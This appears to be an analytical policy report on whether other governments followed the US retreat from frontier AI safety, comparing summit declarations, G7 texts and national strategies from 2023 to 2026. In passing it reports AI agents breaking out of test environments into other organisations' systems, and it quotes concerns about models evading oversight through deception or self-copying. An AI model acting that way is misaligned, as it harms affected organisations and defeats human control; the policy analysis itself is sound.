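# Whether governments outside the United States followed its retreat from frontier AI safety

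## The 2023 to 2024 consensus and the American withdrawal from it

Frontier AI safety policy is government policy on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and the severe harm they might cause. Before 2023 hardly any government had such a policy. By the end of 2024 a group of governments, led by the United States and the United Kingdom, had held summits on the subject, set up bodies to test models and, in a few places, written laws. In January 2025 the United States, home to most of the companies that build these models, began to undo its part of this work. Whether other governments did the same is hard to settle, because the United States kept some of its policies and in 2026 revived others under new names.

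### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions across many fields, so a program that only reads X-rays does not qualify, however accurate it is. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 are far behind it in 2026.

*Frontier risk* means severe harm from such models, chiefly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term excludes biased hiring software, faked images, copyright and lost jobs. Much AI legislation deals with those matters, so a parliament can pass a long AI law that barely addresses frontier risk.

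An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Its best-known work is *pre-deployment testing*, in which staff check a model for dangerous abilities before its release. In most countries they can do this only if the company gives them access under a voluntary commitment. A *binding rule* is a legal duty that an authority can enforce. Lawmakers who want binding rules for frontier models have mostly used a *compute threshold* to decide which models to cover. This is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a law treats a model as high-risk. Computation is a rough proxy for danger, but a company can estimate it before training begins, which nobody can do for a model's skill at writing malware.

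### What governments had agreed by the end of 2024

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments including China's agreed in writing that frontier AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Six months later in Seoul, leading companies promised to publish plans for managing these risks. By the end of 2024, ten members, including the European Union, had joined a network of AI safety institutes. Very little of this was legally binding, although the European Union had also passed a law imposing duties on frontier developers.

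The United States helped found the 2023 to 2024 consensus, and Kamala Harris, Joe Biden's vice-president, represented the country at the first summit. Six days before she left office, she also called it imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI (Harris, 2025, *Statement by Vice President Harris*). Donald Trump's administration kept that goal but gave it more weight relative to others.

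At home, Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that contained the only federal duty aimed specifically at frontier models. Developers who used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model had to tell the government and share their safety test results. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden's term ended. The department also opened the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies took part voluntarily, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

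In legal terms, then, Trump had little to repeal: one reporting duty, resting on an order that any successor could cancel with a signature.

### The retreat of 2025

President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed his own order, which committed the country to "sustain and enhance America's dominance in AI", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). It also called for an AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months* noted that the order gave little detail about what the plan would contain.

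On 11 February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also warned foreign governments against regulating American technology companies more tightly. The safety remark got the headlines, but the warning is more relevant to what other governments did afterwards, because it turned a change in domestic policy into a demand on them.

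In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept its mandate to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and Lutnick added the tasks of evaluating foreign AI systems and guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. The institute had helped to found an international network of testers, and its staff now had instructions to resist some of what the other members might want.

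The Action Plan came out in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Fox News summed up its three aims as faster innovation, leadership in AI diplomacy and security, and the use of private companies to build infrastructure. Trump also signed an order that month to promote the export of "full-stack" American AI technology packages to allies, according to VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*. This is a clear example of *competitiveness framing*, which presents AI policy mainly as a matter of growth, investment and national standing. The plan still supports some safety work, including tests of frontier models by CAISI for national security risks and research into how models work inside and how to control them.

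In December 2025 Trump turned to AI laws within the United States. Congress had passed no general AI law, and states had begun to write their own, including one on frontier models that California adopted that September. Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to look for federal money they could withhold from states with laws they judged onerous. The White House describes this in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) as protecting innovators from an inconsistent and costly patchwork. A president cannot strike down a state law by order, so the effect depended on judges and on Congress, to which the White House offered a legislative framework in March 2026. California did not join the federal retreat. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered work on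 independent oversight and a "kill switch" for rogue models, and Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) quotes him on the federal government's "abject failure".

### What Washington kept

Federal testing survived, and the number of companies with testing agreements rose from two under Biden to five. CAISI kept the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what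 a model is able to do without them.

A month later Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It directs several agencies to develop a secret benchmark of models' cyberattack and defence capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, with no minimum, before other trusted partners receive it. Under a closing clause, the section cannot be read as authorising any compulsory licence or clearance.

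Biden's order selected models by computation and required reporting. Trump's approach selects them by measured ability, which is closer to what worries people, but makes everything optional. Its benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so biological weapons and loss of control don't count towards the threshold. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a separate benchmark for chemical risk, DualChem, which the company Scale AI made in partnership with the government centre and released in October 2026.

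Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the testing achieves, and this became harder during 2026. Officials finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions. In November, Associated Press found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told Associated Press that staff now reported informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with findings on cybersecurity and bioweapons, while others thought that closeness to Trump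 might bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

### The accord, the new word and the guardrails

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The White House responded with the Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia.

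The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended entry into technical systems. An internal team and an outside auditor will each check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee will oversee the process. Nobody can currently enforce these promises, though IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a line that leaves room for later law: "it may make sense to codify these steps". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the promises "morally binding" and that the heads of Microsoft and the chip-maker AMD attended without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of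 testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

That is a fair description of the enforcement, but less so of the content. Companies that monitor whether their models behave as people intend, and whether the models enter systems they should not, are dealing with loss of control, which the June order had left out. The six companies also set some dates at a meeting on 3 December, agreeing to hire the external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first review by the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

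On the day of the accord Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in its writing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the passage telling officials not to acknowledge the old terms. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but the order applies the new term to the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so an American official who uses it may be referring to a chatbot. Officials have 60 days to propose another definition, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, while an unexplained fault had every flight in the country grounded, the homeland security secretary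 corrected a reporter who had asked about AI, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*.

Trump's remarks on guardrails, meaning limits on AI imposed from outside the companies, are harder to reconcile. On 13 September he opposed any slowdown but was not against some guardrails, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*. A day later, Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reported that he had rejected new ones and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology. He posted that the only guardrail needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which Associated Press (2026) contrasted with the British prime minister's call for controls in November. At the United Nations he called safety warnings a "hoax", Fladgate reports. In November he said that he did not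 mind guardrails, so long as the United States did not fall behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) presented this as a sign of openness. It probably was, but he had taken much the same position on 13 September and rejected new guardrails the next day.

Trump's statements changed more than his officials' actions did. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and one of them is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar incidents. The force has 120 days from its first meeting, on 15 October, to decide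 how the government should handle the technology. That meeting did not take up new laws or rules, according to the White House account cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. From January 2025 to December 2026 the administration consistently refused to place binding rules on frontier developers, though much else in its position varied, including how worried it sounded.

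### What would count as following

Saying that another government followed the United States means both that it moved in the same direction and that the American move influenced it.

Whether a government moved in the same direction as the United States has to be judged separately for its words, laws, institutions and conduct, because the United States itself moved differently on each. American words changed most, but words are the weakest evidence. A minister can easily drop "safety" from a speech, and an institute can drop it from its name and keep testing the same models, as the American one did. In law, a government would be following the United States if it repealed, delayed or weakened a binding rule on frontier models, or abandoned a bill that would have created one. An abandoned bill is weaker evidence than a repeal, because bills also fail when elections intervene or legislatures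 run out of time. A government that never planned such a rule has not retreated by lacking one.

*Institutions* can close, lose staff or money, take on a new mandate, or stop publishing. The American centre survived with a new mandate and then went quiet, so a foreign institute may have retreated even if it survived. *Conduct* is what officials do with the powers they have, such as whether they test models, enforce existing rules, investigate incidents, or press companies for access. The American record on conduct is mixed, and in places stronger than in 2024.

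The date of comparison therefore matters. A government that in late 2026 relied on voluntary testing for national security dangers, with no licensing, would have matched American policy at that time but not the position Vance took in Paris.

The second claim, about cause, allows for three ways of moving in the American direction. All the countries in these examples are invented.

*Copying* means changing policy because the United States did. Suppose the technology minister of Varland reads the AI Action Plan, admires it, withdraws her own bill on incident reporting and publishes a strategy with the same three aims. She does this because she takes the American choice as evidence of what a sensible country does, and not because anyone in Washington asked her to.

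*Accommodation* means changing policy to avoid conflict with the United States. Suppose Merrow, a country that exports many cars to the United States, has a bill that would require testing before release. When American negotiators raise the bill alongside car tariffs, Merrow shelves it, though its ministers still believe in it. Middle powers, states with influence over AI policy that are neither the United States nor China, are the most likely to accommodate, because they have rules the United States may object to and exports it can threaten.

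An *independent shift* is a policy change that a government makes for its own reasons. In Sundel, start-ups had complained about a planned AI law since 2023, growth was poor, and the finance ministry had drafted a lighter version before Trump won the 2024 election. The government adopted that version in the spring of 2025. To someone abroad who reads only the headlines, Sundel looks like Varland.

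From outside, the three governments' actions look nearly the same. Distinguishing their motives requires evidence about dates, who asked for what, and what ministers wrote before they had an audience. Even that evidence is biased toward making decisions look independent, because a government that gave in to pressure has every reason to describe its decision as its own. Motives can also be mixed. A finance ministry that always disliked a bill may welcome an American complaint as a reason to drop it. Perhaps the best check is whether a government changes course when the American pressure or example changes. If Washington came to accept binding rules, we would expect Varland to start drafting again and Merrow to bring back its bill, while Sundel would have no reason to act.

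## What summit declarations and national strategies said

Official statements are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, but they are dated and public, and many of the same governments signed successive texts. Between November 2023 and June 2026, leaders and ministers issued seven main joint texts on AI. Five came from AI summits and two from meetings of the G7 (the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy, with the European Union taking part). If allied governments turned away from frontier risk because the United States did, their agreed wording should have changed only after January 2025.

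This section compares the texts using five yes-or-no questions. Does the text mention catastrophic harm, meaning severe harm on a large scale, even if it uses a different adjective? Does it mention loss of control? Does it mention *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a developer or government should act? Does it call for testing specifically before release? Does it set a follow-up, either a next meeting or a task for a particular body? A yes describes only a text's wording, and five of them would not make it binding.

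### Bletchley, 2023

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants. They include both the United States and China, along with Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and most of the large European states. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

In the Bletchley Declaration, participants warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. This covers both a terrorist misusing a model and a model doing damage nobody intended. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

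The declaration also covers loss of control, though less explicitly. It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but a reader new to the subject probably wouldn't take that to mean a system that its operators cannot shut down. The participants mention control again later, when they encourage developers to explain how they will prevent "misuse and issues of control".

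The declaration contains no capability thresholds. The closest it comes is a request that developers be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". A developer could do all of that without stating what level of capability would be too high.

According to the Bletchley Declaration, those who build unusually powerful AI systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, "including through systems for safety testing, through evaluations". This is a request for testing, but it does not specify when, so strictly the declaration did not call for testing before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, records a stronger promise made on 2 November, the day after the declaration came out. Ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and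 Meta, and agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models both before and after release. This was the strongest promise made at Bletchley, and it came from 11 of the 29 participants, not including China.

The participants said they "look forward to meeting again in 2024" and resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier safety.

The Bletchley Declaration already contained some of the language that people now associate with the American retreat. Participants agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and qualified much of what they promised with "as appropriate". The declaration was also a compromise, which matters when comparing later texts with it, and its most famous sentence appears amid a good deal of material on development goals, health and education.

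### Seoul, 2024

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two texts of very different strength. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to a longer statement the next day. The declaration's 11 signatories were the same ones that had backed safety testing at Bletchley.

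Their declaration gets a yes on only one question. It refers to "the broad range of risks from AI" without naming a severe risk, welcomes the safety institutes, and calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". It also looks forward to a third summit in France. An annex promises cooperation on AI safety science, including sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents.

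The ministers wrote the most specific of the seven texts. They recognized that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They said such risks could also come from a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight, "including through safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception", or to copy and adapt itself without human permission. The second description is much closer to a definition of loss of control than anything at Bletchley. In hindsight, it also seems to fairly describe some of what companies reported in 2026.

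The ministerial statement is the first of these documents to mention risk thresholds. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and researchers to identify the level at which risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and they aimed to develop proposals before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the main result of the meeting. The ministers also recognized their growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks, but again they did not ask for these before release. The statement therefore meets four of the report's criteria and narrowly misses the one on testing.

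China, which had taken part at Bletchley, attended the ministerial meeting but was not part of the agreements, according to MLex (2024). Brazil and Ireland had also taken part at Bletchley but do not appear among the ministers, while Mexico and New Zealand do. The most detailed text on frontier risk therefore had slightly fewer countries behind it than the vaguer one, and it lacked China, one of the two countries that matter most.

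### Paris, 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, signed it on the day, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The European Union and the African Union Commission also signed. The French presidency's list, which includes organisations, is longer. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

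The statement contains nothing on catastrophic harm. Its most direct passage on safety is a short paragraph near the end, where the signatories declare that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" and commend the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The only risks they then undertake to address are those to information integrity, meaning false and misleading content. Elsewhere, they say AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but the list does not specify whether "safe" concerns harms from biased hiring tools or from models that can help make a virus.

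The text does not mention loss of control. It lists many other concerns, including access for poorer countries, market concentration, jobs, energy use, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. It includes safety as one of several questions that a "global reflection" on governance should cover.

The Paris statement also leaves out capability thresholds. This is the most telling omission, because 27 countries had said in Seoul nine months earlier that they would propose thresholds at this summit. The statement only notes the voluntary commitments that companies had made at the earlier summits. Another promise from Seoul, which scientists could fulfil without ministers agreeing on a limit, was kept. A panel of scientists published the full International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, in January 2025, shortly before leaders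 met.

The statement does not call for testing before release, or for any testing of dangerous abilities. It does launch a platform to support public-interest AI projects, and it welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency.

On follow-up, the answer is formally yes. Signatories looked forward to a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics in Thailand, the World AI Conference in China and the United Nations' AI for Good summit, although none of these had frontier safety as its purpose. They also reaffirmed a commitment made at the United Nations to set up an independent scientific panel on AI, which released its first thematic brief in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The answer is therefore yes on one of the five questions, compared with three at Bletchley and four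 among the ministers in Seoul.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

The United States did not immediately explain its refusal to sign the statement, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported from the summit for Reuters. Vance's speech the same day, which complained of excessive regulation, is the closest thing to an explanation. The Americans can hardly have objected to strict language on frontier models, because the statement contained none. Judging from the text and the speech, they more likely objected to the statement's references to inclusion, sustainability and a larger role for the United Nations.

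Britain first explained its refusal to sign the Paris declaration by saying that it would "only ever sign up to initiatives" in the national interest and that talks were continuing. A government spokesperson later said the declaration did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or go far enough on the harder questions of national security. On its face, this is the opposite of following the United States, because Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit on AI safety, was objecting that the Paris declaration said too little about that summit's subject.

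Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 would be more convincing if it had applied the same standard a year later. In February 2026, Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on governance or national security than the Paris statement. Two summits are a small sample, and a government may object to one text and not bother to object to another. But Britain took the same position as the United States both times, and the reason it gave fits only its refusal in Paris.

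The Paris statement was not a response to Vance, because its wording was settled before he spoke. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that member states began voting on it on 5 February, extended the vote twice, and unanimously approved it on the evening of the 6th. France and India had also begun the work before Trump returned to office. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group on governance with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group met for seven months before the summit, so it must have started by the summer of 2024. Its brief already ranged from technical standards to ethics guidelines, with safety frameworks as one item.

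The name change came even earlier. In May 2024, while Biden was running for re-election, the leaders in Seoul were already referring to the "AI Action Summit" in France. France had decided to hold a summit about something other than safety before anyone knew who would win. The text may still have been changed at the last minute to please the Americans, and the extended vote in Brussels is consistent with that, but its subject had already changed.

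### New Delhi, 2026

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and won broad support for its declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the text came out late on a Saturday, a day later than most people expected, and that both the United States and China had endorsed it. The endorsers rose from 88 countries and organisations on 21 February to 91 on 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92: 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agency that finances farming. The list includes Russia, Iran, Cuba and every member of the G7.

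The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". In the relevant section, "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers recognize the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that enable innovation. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of a few pages. The answers to the first four questions are no. The answer to the fifth is also no, because the endorsers look forward to "continued cooperation" but name no meeting and give no body a task on frontier models.

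One sentence from New Delhi seems to preserve part of the earlier consensus. At Bletchley, participants affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, endorsers noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The Indian drafters may or may not have worked from the Bletchley text, but their wording is milder, with "security aspects" in place of "risks" and "remains important" in place of "especially urgent".

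Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported critics' complaints that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. Companies separately made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) also covers. Despite the name, these commitments concern data on how people use AI and better evaluation in more languages. Both are worthwhile, but neither has much to do with frontier risk.

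### The G7 in 2025 and 2026

The G7 is a better test than a summit of 90 countries, since seven rich democracies should find it easier to agree on something specific. In June 2025, at Kananaskis in Canada, they agreed to promote AI adoption. "AI for Prosperity" (G7, 2025), a statement issued in the name of all seven leaders, including Trump, promises faster use of AI in public services, help for small firms, work on the energy demands of data centres, and partnerships with poorer countries. Its annex, the AI Adoption Roadmap, aims to take small firms from being "AI-aware to being AI-powered". The word "risks" appears once, referring to the danger that developing countries will suffer disruption and exclusion.

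In 2023 the G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In Seoul, the leaders supported putting the code into practice and, in the same paragraph, recognized the particular responsibility of frontier developers. In Kananaskis, the G7 members proposed using the outcomes of the process to build consumer trust, so that small firms could deploy AI with more confidence. The Kananaskis text sets follow-ups, including a workplan on AI and energy by the end of 2025, but none on frontier models.

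A year later in Evian, France, the G7 briefly returned to frontier models. Its *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) is mainly about trade imbalances, energy and supply chains, but one paragraph refers to "the rapid advancement of capabilities of frontier artificial intelligence models", a concern missing from the 2025 text. In that paragraph the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss opportunities and potential risks, including in the financial sector, and ask the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify best practices. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement. It gets a yes on one of the five questions, because it assigns tasks.

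Most of the change was outside the text. On 12 June, three days before the meeting, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide, according to Bitter (2026) in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then joined a working session with the leaders, where much of the talk was about access. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) describes discussion of a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use advanced American models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of reducing dependence on a few suppliers. These governments now worried about losing access to frontier models as well as about being harmed by them.

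The joint paragraph was also much weaker than the host's position. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told the meeting that regulation had "now become imperative", according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. The joint text had to be acceptable to every participant, including the United States.

### The answers side by side

The last row of the table covers the Call for Control, a statement that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 after that summer's incidents. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders supported it at the launch.

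| Text | Endorsed by US, UK, China | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Capability thresholds | Testing before release | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | All three | Yes | Yes | No | No (testing, but no time stated) | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | US, UK | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | US, UK | Yes ("severe risks") | Yes | Yes | No (external evaluations, no time stated) | Yes |
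| Paris statement, February 2025 | China | No | No | No | No | Yes, but not on frontier risk |
| G7 Kananaskis, June 2025 | US, UK | No | No | No | No | Yes, but not on frontier risk |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | All three | No | No | No | No | No |
| G7 Evian, June 2026 | US, UK | No | No | No | No | Yes, on finance and cybersecurity |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | None at launch | "Serious risks to safety and security" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a proposal for an international body |

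The first three columns of answers went blank between May 2024 and February 2025, and no text that the United States has endorsed since then has filled them. An American veto may well explain this in the G7, but it doesn't explain the Paris text. The United States refused that text, so its drafters had nothing more to gain by leaving frontier risk out, yet the text still omits it.

The number of signatories partly explains the differences in frontier language, which is strongest in Seoul, with 27 countries, and in the Call for Control, with 22 leaders, and weakest in New Delhi, with 90. More countries bring more priorities, and for many of them a shortage of computing power is a more pressing problem than a model that escapes its operators. But the G7, with only seven members, wrote almost nothing about frontier risks, while 28 countries, including China, accepted the word "catastrophic"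 at Bletchley.

The vocabulary dropped from the Paris text in February 2025 had begun to return by the autumn of 2026. Teige (2026) reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that on 9 November governments, researchers and large AI companies backed a declaration in Paris, pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

### National strategies

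A national strategy should show a government's aims more clearly than a summit declaration does, because no foreign government can strike a sentence from it. But ministers write strategies largely to attract investment and coordinate spending, and they put rules elsewhere, so a government whose strategy leaves out frontier risk may still have a strict law on it.

Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* came out on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office. Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, wrote its 50 recommendations for the government. Most concern computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. The best-known target is a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030. Frontier risk comes up mainly in the recommendation to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute and its research on testing models. The plan is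 framed almost entirely around competitiveness, but it cannot have copied the American Action Plan, which appeared six months later. It could have anticipated the American plan after Trump won the election in November, but the Labour government had commissioned it that summer, and a plan of that length takes more than two months to prepare.

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, published in April 2025, proposes very large computing centres called AI gigafactories, better access to data, wider use of AI by industry, more training, and help for firms that must comply with the EU's AI Act. The plan contains no programme on catastrophic harm or loss of control. However, the Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models, so the plan shows what the Commission wanted to promote in 2025 more than what it required.

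Australia's *National AI Plan* of December 2025 has three goals: to capture the opportunities of AI, to spread the benefits and to keep Australians safe. Unlike the British and European plans, it is structured partly around safety. The safety goal relies on a new AI safety institute, at a time when other governments were removing "safety" from the names of theirs. Japan's cabinet approved the country's first AI Basic Plan the same month. The plan aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and also gives Japan's AI safety institute a larger role.

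South Korea's government wants the country to be among the world's top three AI powers, and its presidential AI committee drafted an action plan around that goal in late 2025. In October 2025, Canada's government asked the public what a renewed AI strategy should contain. It listed safe systems and public trust as themes alongside research, adoption, commercialisation, skills and infrastructure.

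None of these documents contains a capability threshold or a request that developers submit models for testing before release. They cover severe harm and loss of control only briefly, if at all. They differ more on follow-up, because Britain, Australia and Japan each attached a testing body to a plan about growth. The American plan of July 2025 similarly kept its testing body while changing the message. The British plan came earlier, which shows that a government could arrive at this combination without an American example.

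### What a count of words misses

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counts the commitments, or separate promises, in the documents that leaders issue at each G7 summit and compares the totals over time. Bitter reports that the share of commitments on digital matters grew at every summit from 2009, reached 47% at Kananaskis in 2025, and fell at Evian. The group counted 182 commitments in Evian's nine documents, 21 of them in the growth statement.

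These numbers reach 2026 but do not isolate frontier risk, and no published count appears to do so for the 2026 texts. Using the digital share instead would give the wrong answer, because it was highest in 2025, when the leaders ignored frontier models, and lower in 2026, when they mentioned them. The growth statement's few sentences on frontier AI would hardly affect any total.

Sorting sentences can also introduce errors when they are read out of context. Bitter cites, as a sign of cooperation between the G7 members on AI, an agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies of artificial intelligence models". The quotation comes from the G7 leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors, and in the full sentence the purpose of the evaluations is to judge the effect on minors' safety. A researcher who coded the shortened version would wrongly record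 a commitment to test frontier models.

The word "safety" appears 12 times in the body of the Bletchley Declaration, but not at all in the New Delhi Declaration or the Kananaskis statement, and only once in the Evian growth statement, in the phrase "social safety nets". Most of the drop is real, but this count treats every replacement of "safety" by "security" as a loss. A replacement can hide a retreat or merely relabel a policy, and readers need the surrounding sentence to tell which. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the new word still covers biological weapons and cyberattacks. It fits loss of control less well, since that danger comes from the system itself and not from someone attacking or misusing it. In the New Delhi text, "security in AI systems" may mean little more than protecting software from hackers.

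A joint declaration is also weak evidence of any one signatory's views, because officials negotiate the wording for weeks and ministers then accept or reject the whole text. Shortly before the New Delhi summit, European delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), in which the number of participating countries was still blank. Germany endorsed the resulting declaration, and seven months later its chancellor backed the Call for Control, which included mandatory testing before release. Germany probably signed what was on offer each time, rather than changing its mind so completely between February and September. The same applies to Australia, Canada, Singapore and Spain, which also endorsed both.

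Hosts shape the agenda as well. Britain chose frontier safety as the subject of its summit. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity, though its ministers still wrote the most detailed passages on severe risk. India organised its declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, beginning with access to AI resources, and opened it with a Sanskrit phrase that it translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Changes in frontier language from year to year therefore partly reflect who was hosting. Comparing texts from the same host reduces this problem. France co-chaired Paris in February 2025 and chaired Evian in June 2026, and only the Evian statement mentions frontier models. Macron was in office for both, so events between the two meetings are a better explanation for the change than a new host's preferences. The change is modest, given how little the Evian paragraph contains.

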